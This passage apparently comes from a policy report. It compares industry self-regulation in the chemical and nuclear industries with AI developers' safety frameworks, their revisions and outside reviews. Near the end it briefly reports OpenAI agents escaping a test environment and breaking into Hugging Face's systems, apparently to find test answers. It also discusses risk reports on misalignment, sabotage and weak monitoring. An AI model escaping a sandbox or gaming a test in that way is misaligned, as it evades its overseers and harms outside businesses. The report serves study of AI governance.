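| Result | No gain on pollution and an early gain on accidents | Large improvement of uncertain cause | Better compliance and less pollution on average |

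A shared reputation gave both chemical companies and nuclear utilities a reason to organise, but it did not ensure that they would change their conduct. Chemical companies could hope to repair their reputation through better public relations, whereas nuclear utilities had to prevent the next accident. The chemical association had about 160 members in the programme by 1996, so a careless company could go unnoticed more easily there than among the 26 nuclear utilities.

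The quality of inspection mattered as much as its independence. The nuclear inspectors included people who ran reactors, and they watched operators at work. Responsible Care's auditors were also independent, but they mainly examined management systems. Good inspection requires companies to show knowledgeable outsiders a great deal. The oil spill commission thought this would be harder in offshore drilling, where companies use many different technologies and worry that inspectors will reveal trade secrets to competitors. Oil executives also wanted assurance that cooperating on safety would not expose them to claims under antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors.

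The effect of direct rivalry is harder to assess, because the industry with the least rivalry and the most demanding inspections also had the greatest fear of a shared disaster and the strongest regulator. ISO 14001 shows that competitors will accept some discipline when customers reward it, but none of the cases involved companies giving up a large commercial lead because their peers thought it was right.

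### Does peer pressure work only with a regulator behind it?

King and Lenox suspected that the nuclear institute succeeded because the government could punish companies that ignored it. Rees had called the nuclear regulator a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010) reported that Bill Reilly, co-chair of the oil spill commission, similarly wanted any self-governing body for the oil industry to have very strong backing from a government regulator.

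Between 2004 and 2009, offshore drilling workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The oil spill commission attributed the difference to regulation and local safety culture. European governments made companies show that they had a complete system for managing safety, while the American trade association spent years resisting such a rule. The comparison shows that belonging to the same global industry did not produce the same conduct everywhere, but it does not separate the effect of the law from that of local working habits.

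There was a similar problem in banking. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees American financial markets, let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The commission's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it in 2008, after several of the banks had badly misjudged the housing market.

The best evidence on the other side is the early fall in accidents under Responsible Care, which came before the programme had outside auditors and without any expulsions. The nuclear institute also had some leverage independent of the government, since sites with poor grades paid more for insurance. Some critics thought the government regulator was too weak to deserve much credit. POGO's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who* (1999), a report by a campaigning group, quotes one of the regulator's officials complaining in 1987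 that the agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself. But the regulator closed Peach Bottom that same year. Even a lenient regulator can back up peer pressure if companies believe it will eventually act.

Companies can improve one another's conduct without a regulator when the improvement also benefits the company that makes it, as better accident prevention usually does. When most of the benefit goes to others, the evidence suggests that peer pressure needs support from someone who can impose a real loss, such as a government, an insurer or a large customer. Independent checks are not a substitute, since certification under Responsible Care had no measurable effect.

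Penalties may also help companies that want to behave well. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Policing pollution*, a study of Responsible Care, argues that most firms' voluntary compliance may depend on forcing a minority of free riders to comply. A manager who thinks cleaner production is right may still refuse to pay for it if a rival can undercut the company by polluting. If a regulator stops the rival, the manager is free to act on the norm. Compliance in a regulated industry therefore does not show that everyone is acting from fear of penalties.

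All three bodies worked in countries that already had laws on pollution and safety, so we cannot tell from their records what peers would achieve without a regulator. American power companies came closer to operating without one when they handled coal ash, the toxic waste left by burning coal. Political opposition blocked regulation, and the companies managed the waste under a voluntary plan drawn up by an industry group. In 2008 a dam gave way in Tennessee and released more than a billion gallons of ash. One failure does not prove that the plan made no difference elsewhere, but the oil spill commission cited it as a warning against letting an industry's promises replace government oversight.

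## Which safety norms have spread among AI developers, and by what route?

Publishing a safety framework has spread further than any other safety norm that AI developers have tried to establish. One company had a framework in September 2023, and twelve had one by the end of February 2025, before any American state required it. Seven of the twelve published within a week of a deadline agreed with governments, so although the rise resembles a norm cascade, the numbers alone don't show that developers influenced one another.

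### From one framework to twelve

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Such a policy might name the ability to help someone with basic scientific training build a biological weapon, and specify the safeguards that must be in place before the developer goes further with a model that has that ability. Anthropic, which develops Claude, published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic probably needed little persuading to adopt METR's idea, because its founders had left OpenAI partly over concerns about safety.

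OpenAI followed three months later with its Preparedness Framework. By then a rival had set an example, and Britain had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park that November. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the next summit opened in Seoul.

At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea and China signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a framework for severe risks, with thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The frameworks were due before the Paris summit, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline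 as 10 February 2025. Four more companies joined later: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia.

The dates below come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which collects every public version of the frameworks. The routes are judgements based on timing and circumstance, and a norm may have spread by more than one.

| Developer | First framework | Most likely route | Main reason for thinking so |
|---|---|---|---|
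| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | Outside experts | METR had proposed the design |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | Imitation and a government's request | It followed both Anthropic's policy and the Bletchley summit |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | Imitation and a government's request | Two rivals had frameworks and the Seoul summit was days away |
| Naver | 17 June 2024 | A government's request | It had signed at Seoul, in its home country, a month before |
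| Magic | 2 July 2024 | Imitation | It was not among the sixteen who signed at Seoul |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | A government's request | Seoul deadline |
| G42 | 6–11 February 2025 | A government's request | Seoul deadline |
| Cohere | 6–11 February 2025 | A government's request | Seoul deadline |
| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | A government's request | Seoul deadline |
| Amazon | 9 February 2025 | A government's request | Seoul deadline |
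| xAI | 10 February 2025 (draft) | A government's request | Seoul deadline |
| Nvidia | 17 February 2025 | A government's request | It joined the Seoul commitments late and published a week after the deadline |

Staff who changed employers probably took the idea with them, but no developer's decision to adopt it clearly depended on them. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, so the people behind the first two frameworks knew one another's thinking well before either company published.

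The count has not risen since. METR counted twelve in December 2025, and Zhu found twelve in September 2026. Of the other eight Seoul signatories, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document covers AI that runs on its devices. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers on safety, still recommended that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, publish a framework. It recommended the same to Alibaba and DeepSeek, which are not Seoul signatories.

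### What the frameworks share

METR looked for nine elements in the twelve frameworks. All twelve describe safeguards for models in use, some form of oversight and a way of updating the policy. Eleven commit the developer to protecting the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, which a thief could copy to run the model. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven discuss how to make tests demanding enough to bring out a model's full abilities.

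Six frameworks contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Cohere's contains four and covers risks such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. Most of the others focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and, in many cases, AI that could automate AI research. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and models that pursue aims their developers did not intend.

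Companies measure the same danger differently. Anthropic's threshold for weapons was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them. OpenAI's depends on how much a model would help a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Until June 2026, xAI used a numerical threshold and would deploy a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), frameworks also differ in how often developers test, how large a margin they leave below a threshold, and whether the last resort is to pause development or to delete the weights.

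So the twelve companies have adopted a common format more than a common standard. Two of them could test the same model, follow their own frameworks faithfully and disagree about whether to release it. Finnemore and Sikkink expect clear and specific norms to spread best, and the duty to publish a framework was specific enough. Loose requirements for its content may also have helped, because a company could join without accepting anyone else's idea of an unacceptable risk.

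### The Chinese commitments

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that they promised to assess models before public release, test them throughout their life cycle and fix vulnerabilities promptly. A revised version in July 2025 also covered the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five new companies signed it.

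The Chinese pledges partly overlap with the Seoul commitments. Both call for testing before release, attempts to break a model's safeguards and continued attention to risk after release. But the Chinese pledges, as Zhang and colleagues describe them, are general promises of good management, whereas a Seoul signatory must state in advance what result would make it stop, and publish this. Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators require frameworks with such thresholds, which suggests that they do not think the existing pledges include them.

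Chinese developers also had little to gain at home from publishing a voluntary, American-style safety framework, because they already had to satisfy their government's regulator. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment. These rules mainly govern content, including the protection of "core socialist values", and only partly address catastrophic risks.

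In July 2025 the research institute Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published the closest Chinese equivalent, a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework meant as a model for others. It covers biological threats, cyberattacks and loss of control, with "yellow lines" that call for more protection and "red lines" that can stop further development or release. Neither METR nor Zhu counts it among the twelve, though a broader definition would make it the thirteenth. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking without publishing the results. A developer may therefore adopt some safety practices without accepting the norm of explaining them publicly.

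### From a promise to a legal duty

The European Union was the first to make safety frameworks part of how companies comply with a law. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks but gives little detail on how. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, whose safety chapter requires signatories to have a "safety and security framework". Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and the others must show it in another way.

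The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. No major Chinese developer is on the list. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the Code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, declining those on copyright and transparency. Neither company rejected safety frameworks themselves. Meta already had one and published a fuller version in April 2026, and the chapter xAI signed requires one.

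In the United States, the states acted first. California's governor vetoed a demanding bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed a much narrower one, SB 53, a year later. SB 53 requires a large developer's published framework to describe how the company has incorporated national and international standards (Governor of California, 2025). New York and Illinois then passed similar laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) give their effective dates.

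| Rule | Dates | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Published 10 July 2025; the EU could enforce the underlying law on models from 2 August 2026 | Framework with measurable levels of risk, including one no model has yet reached; review at least every twelve months; incident reports within two to fifteen days |
| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it; justify material changes within thirty days; report incidents within fifteen days, or one day if lives are at risk; protect whistleblowers |
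| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework and follow it; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to California's, with independent audits every year from 2028 |

SB 53 applies its fullest duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that this covers about five to eight companies. The EU's rules reach smaller models and carry heavier penalties. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The EU sent developers its first formal requests for information three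 weeks after gaining these powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Lawmakers have mostly written into law what developers were already doing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and found that modest proposals close to industry practice had become law while the most demanding had failed. Legislators dropped SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. Drafts of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but the requirement was removed before either was signed, and only Illinois kept one.

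The laws also influenced the frameworks. On 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI replaced its Risk Management Framework with a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework", almost exactly the law's term. Anthropic had published a separate compliance document eleven days earlier. Microsoft had voluntarily promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to every twelve, the legal minimum, explaining that it was aligning the schedule with "regulatory obligations".

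Legislators may yet go beyond industry practice. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November 2026 California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, and also describes a new federal bill. The federal government has so far relied on voluntary promises, such as the White House accord of September 2026.

### A norm that did not take hold

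An earlier attempt to establish a safety norm went differently. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text in plausible English, but published only a small version because it feared people would use the largest one to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It hoped other researchers would also begin to weigh the dangers of a model before publishing it. OpenAI released bigger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

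Some developers at first followed OpenAI's practice of releasing a model in stages. In *GPT-2: 6-month follow-up* (2019), OpenAI reported that Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had adopted similar staged releases. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained what he believed was a copy of the full GPT-2 model and planned to publish it. He changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, which is about as close to persuasion as any recorded case comes.

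This restraint did not last. In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University published their own full-sized version of GPT-2, arguing that others could easily do the same. Leahy later helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that released a series of open language models from 2021 because it thought open access would help safety research. Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek later published the weights of far more capable models, and OpenAI resumed releasing open weights in August 2025.

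Staged release had to displace an older norm. Computer scientists generally think they should publish their work so that others can check and build on it. Developers who release weights therefore seldom make excuses for doing so, and many present openness as a virtue. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, this lack of excuses is a sign that no norm of restraint binds them. The harm was also hard to see in 2019, when most people could imagine nothing worse from GPT-2 than large amounts of badly written text.

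The two norms also differ in how much one developer's refusal affects the others. If Mistral publishes no safety framework, Anthropic's is no less useful. But once one developer has published a model's weights, others achieve little by withholding an equally capable model, and they may lose users to the open one. Publishing a framework also required little of developers, and governments had set a date for it, while nobody set one for restraint in publishing models.

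Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models private today. This is consistent with the norm of 2019, but secrecy also protects their revenue, so we can't tell from it whether they would withhold a model at a loss. Developers do show restraint again when a danger is concrete. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Anthropic based that decision on the abilities of one model, and developers have not made it a general rule.

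### Did frameworks reach a tipping point?

Whether passing a one-third threshold set off the rapid growth in adoption depends on what counts as adoption. If it means having a framework, the growth started first. Five of the twenty Seoul signatories had frameworks by July 2024, and the share passed one third only between 6 and 8 February 2025, a few days after Meta's framework had begun the rush. If signing at Seoul counts as adoption, most of the cascade happened in a single day, much as it did when governments signed the landmine treaty in Ottawa.

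The nine developers in the *AI Safety Index* make a better population, because they include Chinese companies that never signed at Seoul. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, exactly a third of the nine, had adopted the norm by May 2024. Meta and xAI followed in February 2025, but none of the other four has done so in the nineteen months since. Finnemore and Sikkink's hypothesis needs testing against norms that reached a third of their population and then stopped spreading, and this may be one. Nineteen months is a long time in AI, though it is short compared with the eighty years that women's suffrage took to reach its threshold.

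Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were early adopters and among the most capable developers, so critical adopters led the change. By contrast, the great powers followed others on women's suffrage, and several stayed out of the landmine ban. The three developers' example gave the Seoul negotiators a practical model to generalise. DeepSeek and Alibaba may also be critical, because the norm may not achieve its purpose without them. Anyone can download their models, so people turned away by other developers' safeguards could use a dangerous capability in an open model instead.

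### Peers, governments or the same few experts?

Government pressure best explains when companies published their safety frameworks. After Magic published its framework in July 2024, seven months passed without a new one, and then seven appeared in fifteen days. If companies had simply been copying one another, their frameworks would probably have appeared over a longer period. All twelve companies with frameworks signed the Seoul commitments at some point.

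The pledge was not enough by itself. Eight of the twenty signatories did not keep to it, and they faced few consequences for missing the deadline beyond bad marks from campaigners. The companies that signed may also have been those most willing to publish anyway, which is the selection problem that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom found in treaties. The request also came with some political pressure, because in 2024 the EU was enacting its AI Act and California was debating SB 1047, which gave developers a reason to show that voluntary measures could work.

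A common origin among experts better explains the norms' content. In July 2023, two months before the first framework, Markus Anderljung and more than twenty co-authors published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which proposed risk assessments and safety standards for the most capable models. Several co-authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. Two years later, Anderljung was one of the nine experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Yoshua Bengio, another of the nine, had publicly supported SB 1047. CSIS concludes that the American and European rules developed together among the same companies, academics and campaigners, and that neither side simply copied the other.

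METR proposed the first framework, described the common elements of those that followed, and then wrote *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for developers to adapt. That template draws mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on METR's own survey of company policies. If two frameworks resemble each other, one company may have copied the other, or both may have taken advice from the same people. Shared advice would be an example of DiMaggio and Powell's normative pressure.

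That leaves less for direct peer influence to explain, but does not rule it out. A competitor had already published a policy when OpenAI published its own. Magic is the best example, because it was a small start-up outside the original sixteen and faced no deadline when it published, although it may also have taken expert advice. The pioneers probably had more influence indirectly, through governments. Anthropic and OpenAI showed that a company could publish such a document and stay in business, and governments then asked everyone else for one.

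The contents of the frameworks are weak evidence of companies' motives. All three companies that published before Seoul have every element on METR's list, compared with three of the nine that published later. This fits the idea that the first adopters believed in the frameworks and some later ones did only what was expected of them. But the early adopters also had larger safety teams than most of the others, and METR compared their second or third versions with several companies' first. A complete framework also doesn't show that a company will follow it when doing so is expensive.

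Lewis was able to ask ambassadors how they had changed their minds. Similar interviews with the people who drafted the later frameworks would help here, at least to learn whose policies they consulted. New frameworks from the largest companies will no longer be much evidence that the norm can spread between companies by itself, because laws now require many of them to publish one. A framework from a developer too small for these laws, with no summit approaching, would be better evidence.

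## Do AI developers keep their safety norms when keeping them becomes costly?

Publishing a safety framework costs a company little, but following it becomes expensive when tests show that the company's best model has crossed a threshold, because the company may then have to hold the model back while rivals sell theirs. Anthropic and OpenAI have both loosened their potentially most expensive promises before having to keep them. Meanwhile, Anthropic has published more bad news about its own models than it used to.

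### What would count as conviction?

An actor that has internalised a norm keeps it after the rewards for doing so end, which is why the timing test on states was based on how they behaved after leaving an organisation. AI developers have no comparable organisation to leave, so the nearest equivalent is a moment when keeping a safety norm starts to do a company more harm than good, through lost sales, a lost lead over competitors or embarrassment.

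| What a developer does | What it suggests | Why it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back a model while a rival sells a similar one | Conviction | The model may have been unready or too expensive to run |
| Publishes damaging findings that no law requires | Conviction | A reputation for candour helps to win customers and staff |
| Keeps a rule until rivals ignore it, then drops it openly | Calculation | The company may have decided that the rule does no good if only one developer follows it |
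| Keeps a rule on paper while practice falls short | Decoupling | Nobody at the company may have noticed |
| Describes new promises clearly and weakened ones vaguely | Decoupling | The writers may simply care more about the new ones |

In May 2025, Anthropic came close to a test of whether it would keep its safety commitments when doing so was costly. It could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed its threshold for weapons-related capabilities, so it applied the stricter safeguards that its policy required. But eight days earlier, it had made those safeguards easier to meet by narrowing their security standard, which no longer required protection against some insiders who might steal the model.

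### Did companies do what they told the White House?

In 2023 fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them the next year. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its systems. They looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

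The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13. The companies did worst on protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of compliance, so these scores suggest decoupling but do not prove it. The companies had promised to report publicly on just one of the eight commitments, and describing security measures in detail may help someone steal a model's weights. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they have few weights to protect. The study therefore cannot show whether a company that scored zero on a commitment broke it or kept it without publishing evidence. It also cannot show what the companies would have done without the commitments, a problem that Downs, Rocke and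 Barsoom raised about treaties.

Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher. The most committed companies may have signed first, but early signers may also have had more staff to write safety reports.

### How firm are the promises?

A promise has to be specific before a company can be said to have broken it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, include whether a company states how much risk it will accept and who has the authority to stop a project.

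Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent; the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so companies could improve a good deal by copying one another, without waiting for new research.

The frameworks are weakest where they would matter most if safety became expensive. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important steps such as pausing development, and leave it unclear who makes the final decision. No company scored above 25 per cent on defining the risk it would tolerate. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies gave internal auditors no role.

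A developer that has promised only to consider a pause can keep developing without breaking its promise, so its compliance is very weak evidence that it believes in the norm. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful for helping companies improve their own methods than for helping outsiders hold those companies to account.

Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework contained a commitment but could not check whether the company followed it, so the scores don't measure how safe each company is. They also accept that low scores may be natural in a field this young, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their rules.

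### What happens when companies revise their frameworks?

Seven developers had published at least two versions of their frameworks by September 2026. Zhu tracked how individual commitments changed across twelve revisions and counted a change as material if it affected what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a bad result.

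Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75 per cent weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The frameworks also gained 173 new commitments, a third of them from Meta's 2026 revision. If we include these additions, the share falls to slightly under half of all changes.

Zhu also asked whether someone who read only a company's own account of a revision would learn what had changed. xAI had published no account of any of its four revisions. For the eight other revisions Zhu checked this way, the companies did not clearly identify 64 per cent of the material changes. They left out 30 per cent, and for the other 34 per cent they named only the general subject, without saying what had changed or in which direction. Google DeepMind, for example, had set a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI research, and gave a doubling of the earlier pace as an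 illustration. It dropped the illustration in its next version, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

Companies failed to identify 70 per cent of weakenings clearly, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. Zhu thinks this fits decoupling, because an organisation that wants to look responsible has reason to advertise what it adds and say less about what it loosens. But companies left out 33 per cent of weakenings and 30 per cent of strengthenings completely, so most of the difference comes from changes they described vaguely.

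Language models did much of the coding, and no other person independently checked Zhu's judgements. The study also compares companies' announcements with their policies, so it cannot show whether what companies did matched either.

### Two revisions that made safety depend on rivals

The two best-known revisions both changed what a developer would do if its competitors were less careful.

| Developer and dates | Earlier promise | Later promise |
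|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 to April 2025 | Release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, is medium or lower | Require strong safeguards for highly capable models, but possibly adjust them if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Anthropic, May 2025 to February 2026 | Pause the training of a model that needs stronger security until that security is in place | Delay a highly capable model as needed if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one |

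#### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI reasoned that if a rival released a dangerous system without safeguards, the world would already be less safe, and OpenAI's own safeguards would prevent less harm. Under the new clause, OpenAI could relax its requirements only after confirming that a rival had released such a system and judging that the change would not add meaningfully to the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI disclosed the clause in its list of changes.

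Critics, including Stelling and colleagues, warn that safeguards could weaken across the industry if every developer measures risk against its competitors. Suppose one company releases a model with weak safeguards, and a second lowers its own to just above that level. A third can then cite two competitors, rather than one, to justify lowering its own. Each company has followed its own policy, yet the usual level of protection has fallen. Google DeepMind added a similar provision to the third version of its framework, which allows it to consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose.

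Coggins and colleagues (2025) object to the whole document in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*.

OpenAI's clause makes restraint conditional, which is what a calculating company would want. But conditional norms can last, as the ban on gas did between Britain and Germany. The clause shows that OpenAI wanted the option of responding to a careless rival, but not how readily it would use that option.

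#### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's promise to pause weakened in stages. In 2023 the company committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever its models' abilities outpaced its safety procedures. Under the second version of its policy, from October 2024, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it could not apply the required safeguards immediately. It still promised to pause training in some cases where security was inadequate.

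Version 3 replaced that promise in February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic will delay development if it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The delay will last until Anthropic has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The company also dropped a commitment to delete a model's weights in some circumstances.

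In its announcement, Anthropic said it wanted to acknowledge the difficulties openly and restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels of danger. It aimed for commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment". It moved its more demanding proposals into a separate set of recommendations for the whole industry and promised regular reports on the risks from its models.

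Zhu criticises how Anthropic explained the revision. Anthropic had published marked-up copies showing every edit for most of its revisions, but not for this one, its largest. In an explanation of about 14,000 words, the company clearly identified 28 of the 86 material changes. It explained the end of the unilateral pause at length but did not mention that it had stopped promising to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

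Anthropic's promise to pause unilaterally failed the test of an internalised norm, because the company withdrew it when keeping it seemed likely to become costly. The new wording makes delay depend on what rivals are doing. The five states that left the landmine treaty similarly withdrew when staying seemed likely to become costly.

Anthropic may still have cared about the danger. Someone who sincerely wants to prevent a catastrophe may believe that a careful developer that stops alone only gives the lead to a less careful one. But a company that simply wanted to keep selling could make the same argument, so Anthropic's use of it is weak evidence of its motives. Anthropic did treat the change as something it had to justify. As with the landmine withdrawals, this suggests that a norm still existed, but not that Anthropic believed in it.

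### Standards that slip without anyone deciding to lower them

Revised documents show only the changes someone chose to write down. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that standards can also erode in daily practice when nothing visibly goes wrong. They take the term "normalisation of deviance" from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger*.

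Engineers had known for years that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. Each time a shuttle returned safely, the damage seemed more acceptable. On the night before Challenger's last launch, engineers warned that cold weather might make the seals fail. NASA should have required proof that the launch was safe, but by then it expected the engineers to prove that it was unsafe. The managers who approved the launch sincerely believed that the shuttle would survive.

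Barkett and colleagues find the same four causes in this disaster, in the Three Mile Island accident and in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and think all four are present in AI companies. Pressure to release products makes caution look like an obstacle. After several releases without a disaster, the next release seems safe. Safety staff may learn of a danger that the people who decide on a release never hear about. And outside oversight is weak because the companies write their own policies, run their own tests and enforce the results themselves.

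On this account, a developer can lose a safety norm without calculating that it should drop the norm or having only pretended to hold it. Its staff may keep believing in safety while their idea of what is safe enough changes. Internalisation would offer little protection against this, because people who follow a standard out of habit may not notice that it has changed.

Barkett and colleagues describe their contribution as mainly conceptual and admit that they cannot prove the process is under way in AI companies. Their three cases all ended in disaster, so the cases can show how standards slip but not how often that leads to disaster. They also acknowledge that AI developers talk about these dangers far more than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage.

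AI development has also had visible failures. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that after a wave of such incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. Anthropic went further in November and postponed training its next model.

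Slowing down training is better evidence of commitment than adding a paragraph to a policy, because it gives rivals time to advance. But the incidents also gave the companies selfish reasons to slow down, since a developer whose agents attack other businesses may lose customers or face lawsuits. Cotra points out that companies rarely make safety claims that outsiders can verify. Without knowing how much training each company gave up, we cannot say how large the sacrifice was.

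### What did outside reviewers find at Anthropic?

In October 2025, Anthropic published its first report on the risk that its models would act against their developers' intentions and contribute to a catastrophe, along with an independent review by METR. Its policy did not yet require such a report. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, rate the risk as "very low" and describe the report as practice for possible future obligations.

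By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from such misaligned models to "low". Its risk report also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that detect dangerous requests, which it had not noticed earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic's practice fell short of its policy during that time, although there is no sign that anyone intended this.

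In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi lists other awkward admissions by Anthropic, including that unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources once ran without monitoring. He thinks Anthropic revealed alarming information that it could have kept to itself. These disclosures are some of the better evidence that the company believes in its safety norms, because a company that cared only about appearances would have left much of this out. But Anthropic markets itself partly as the careful developer, and admitting mistakes may help it keep that reputation.

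In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they based this mainly on its models' limited capabilities and less on its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

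If the risk is low because the models are not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, Anthropic's safety norms have not been needed much to keep it low. They will matter more as the models improve, and Anthropic will probably have to give up more to keep them.

METR had limited access to the company. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions while it checked their review. A company that allows criticism it could have blocked accepts some disadvantage, but a reviewer who needs the company's permission to publish is less independent than a government inspector.

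METR had much wider access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI will speed up AI research faster than developers can manage. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low in July, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had updated its threshold for automated research since its previous report. When a company sets and revises its own threshold and judges whether its models have crossed it, outsiders need a good deal of access to tell whether the company has kept its promise.

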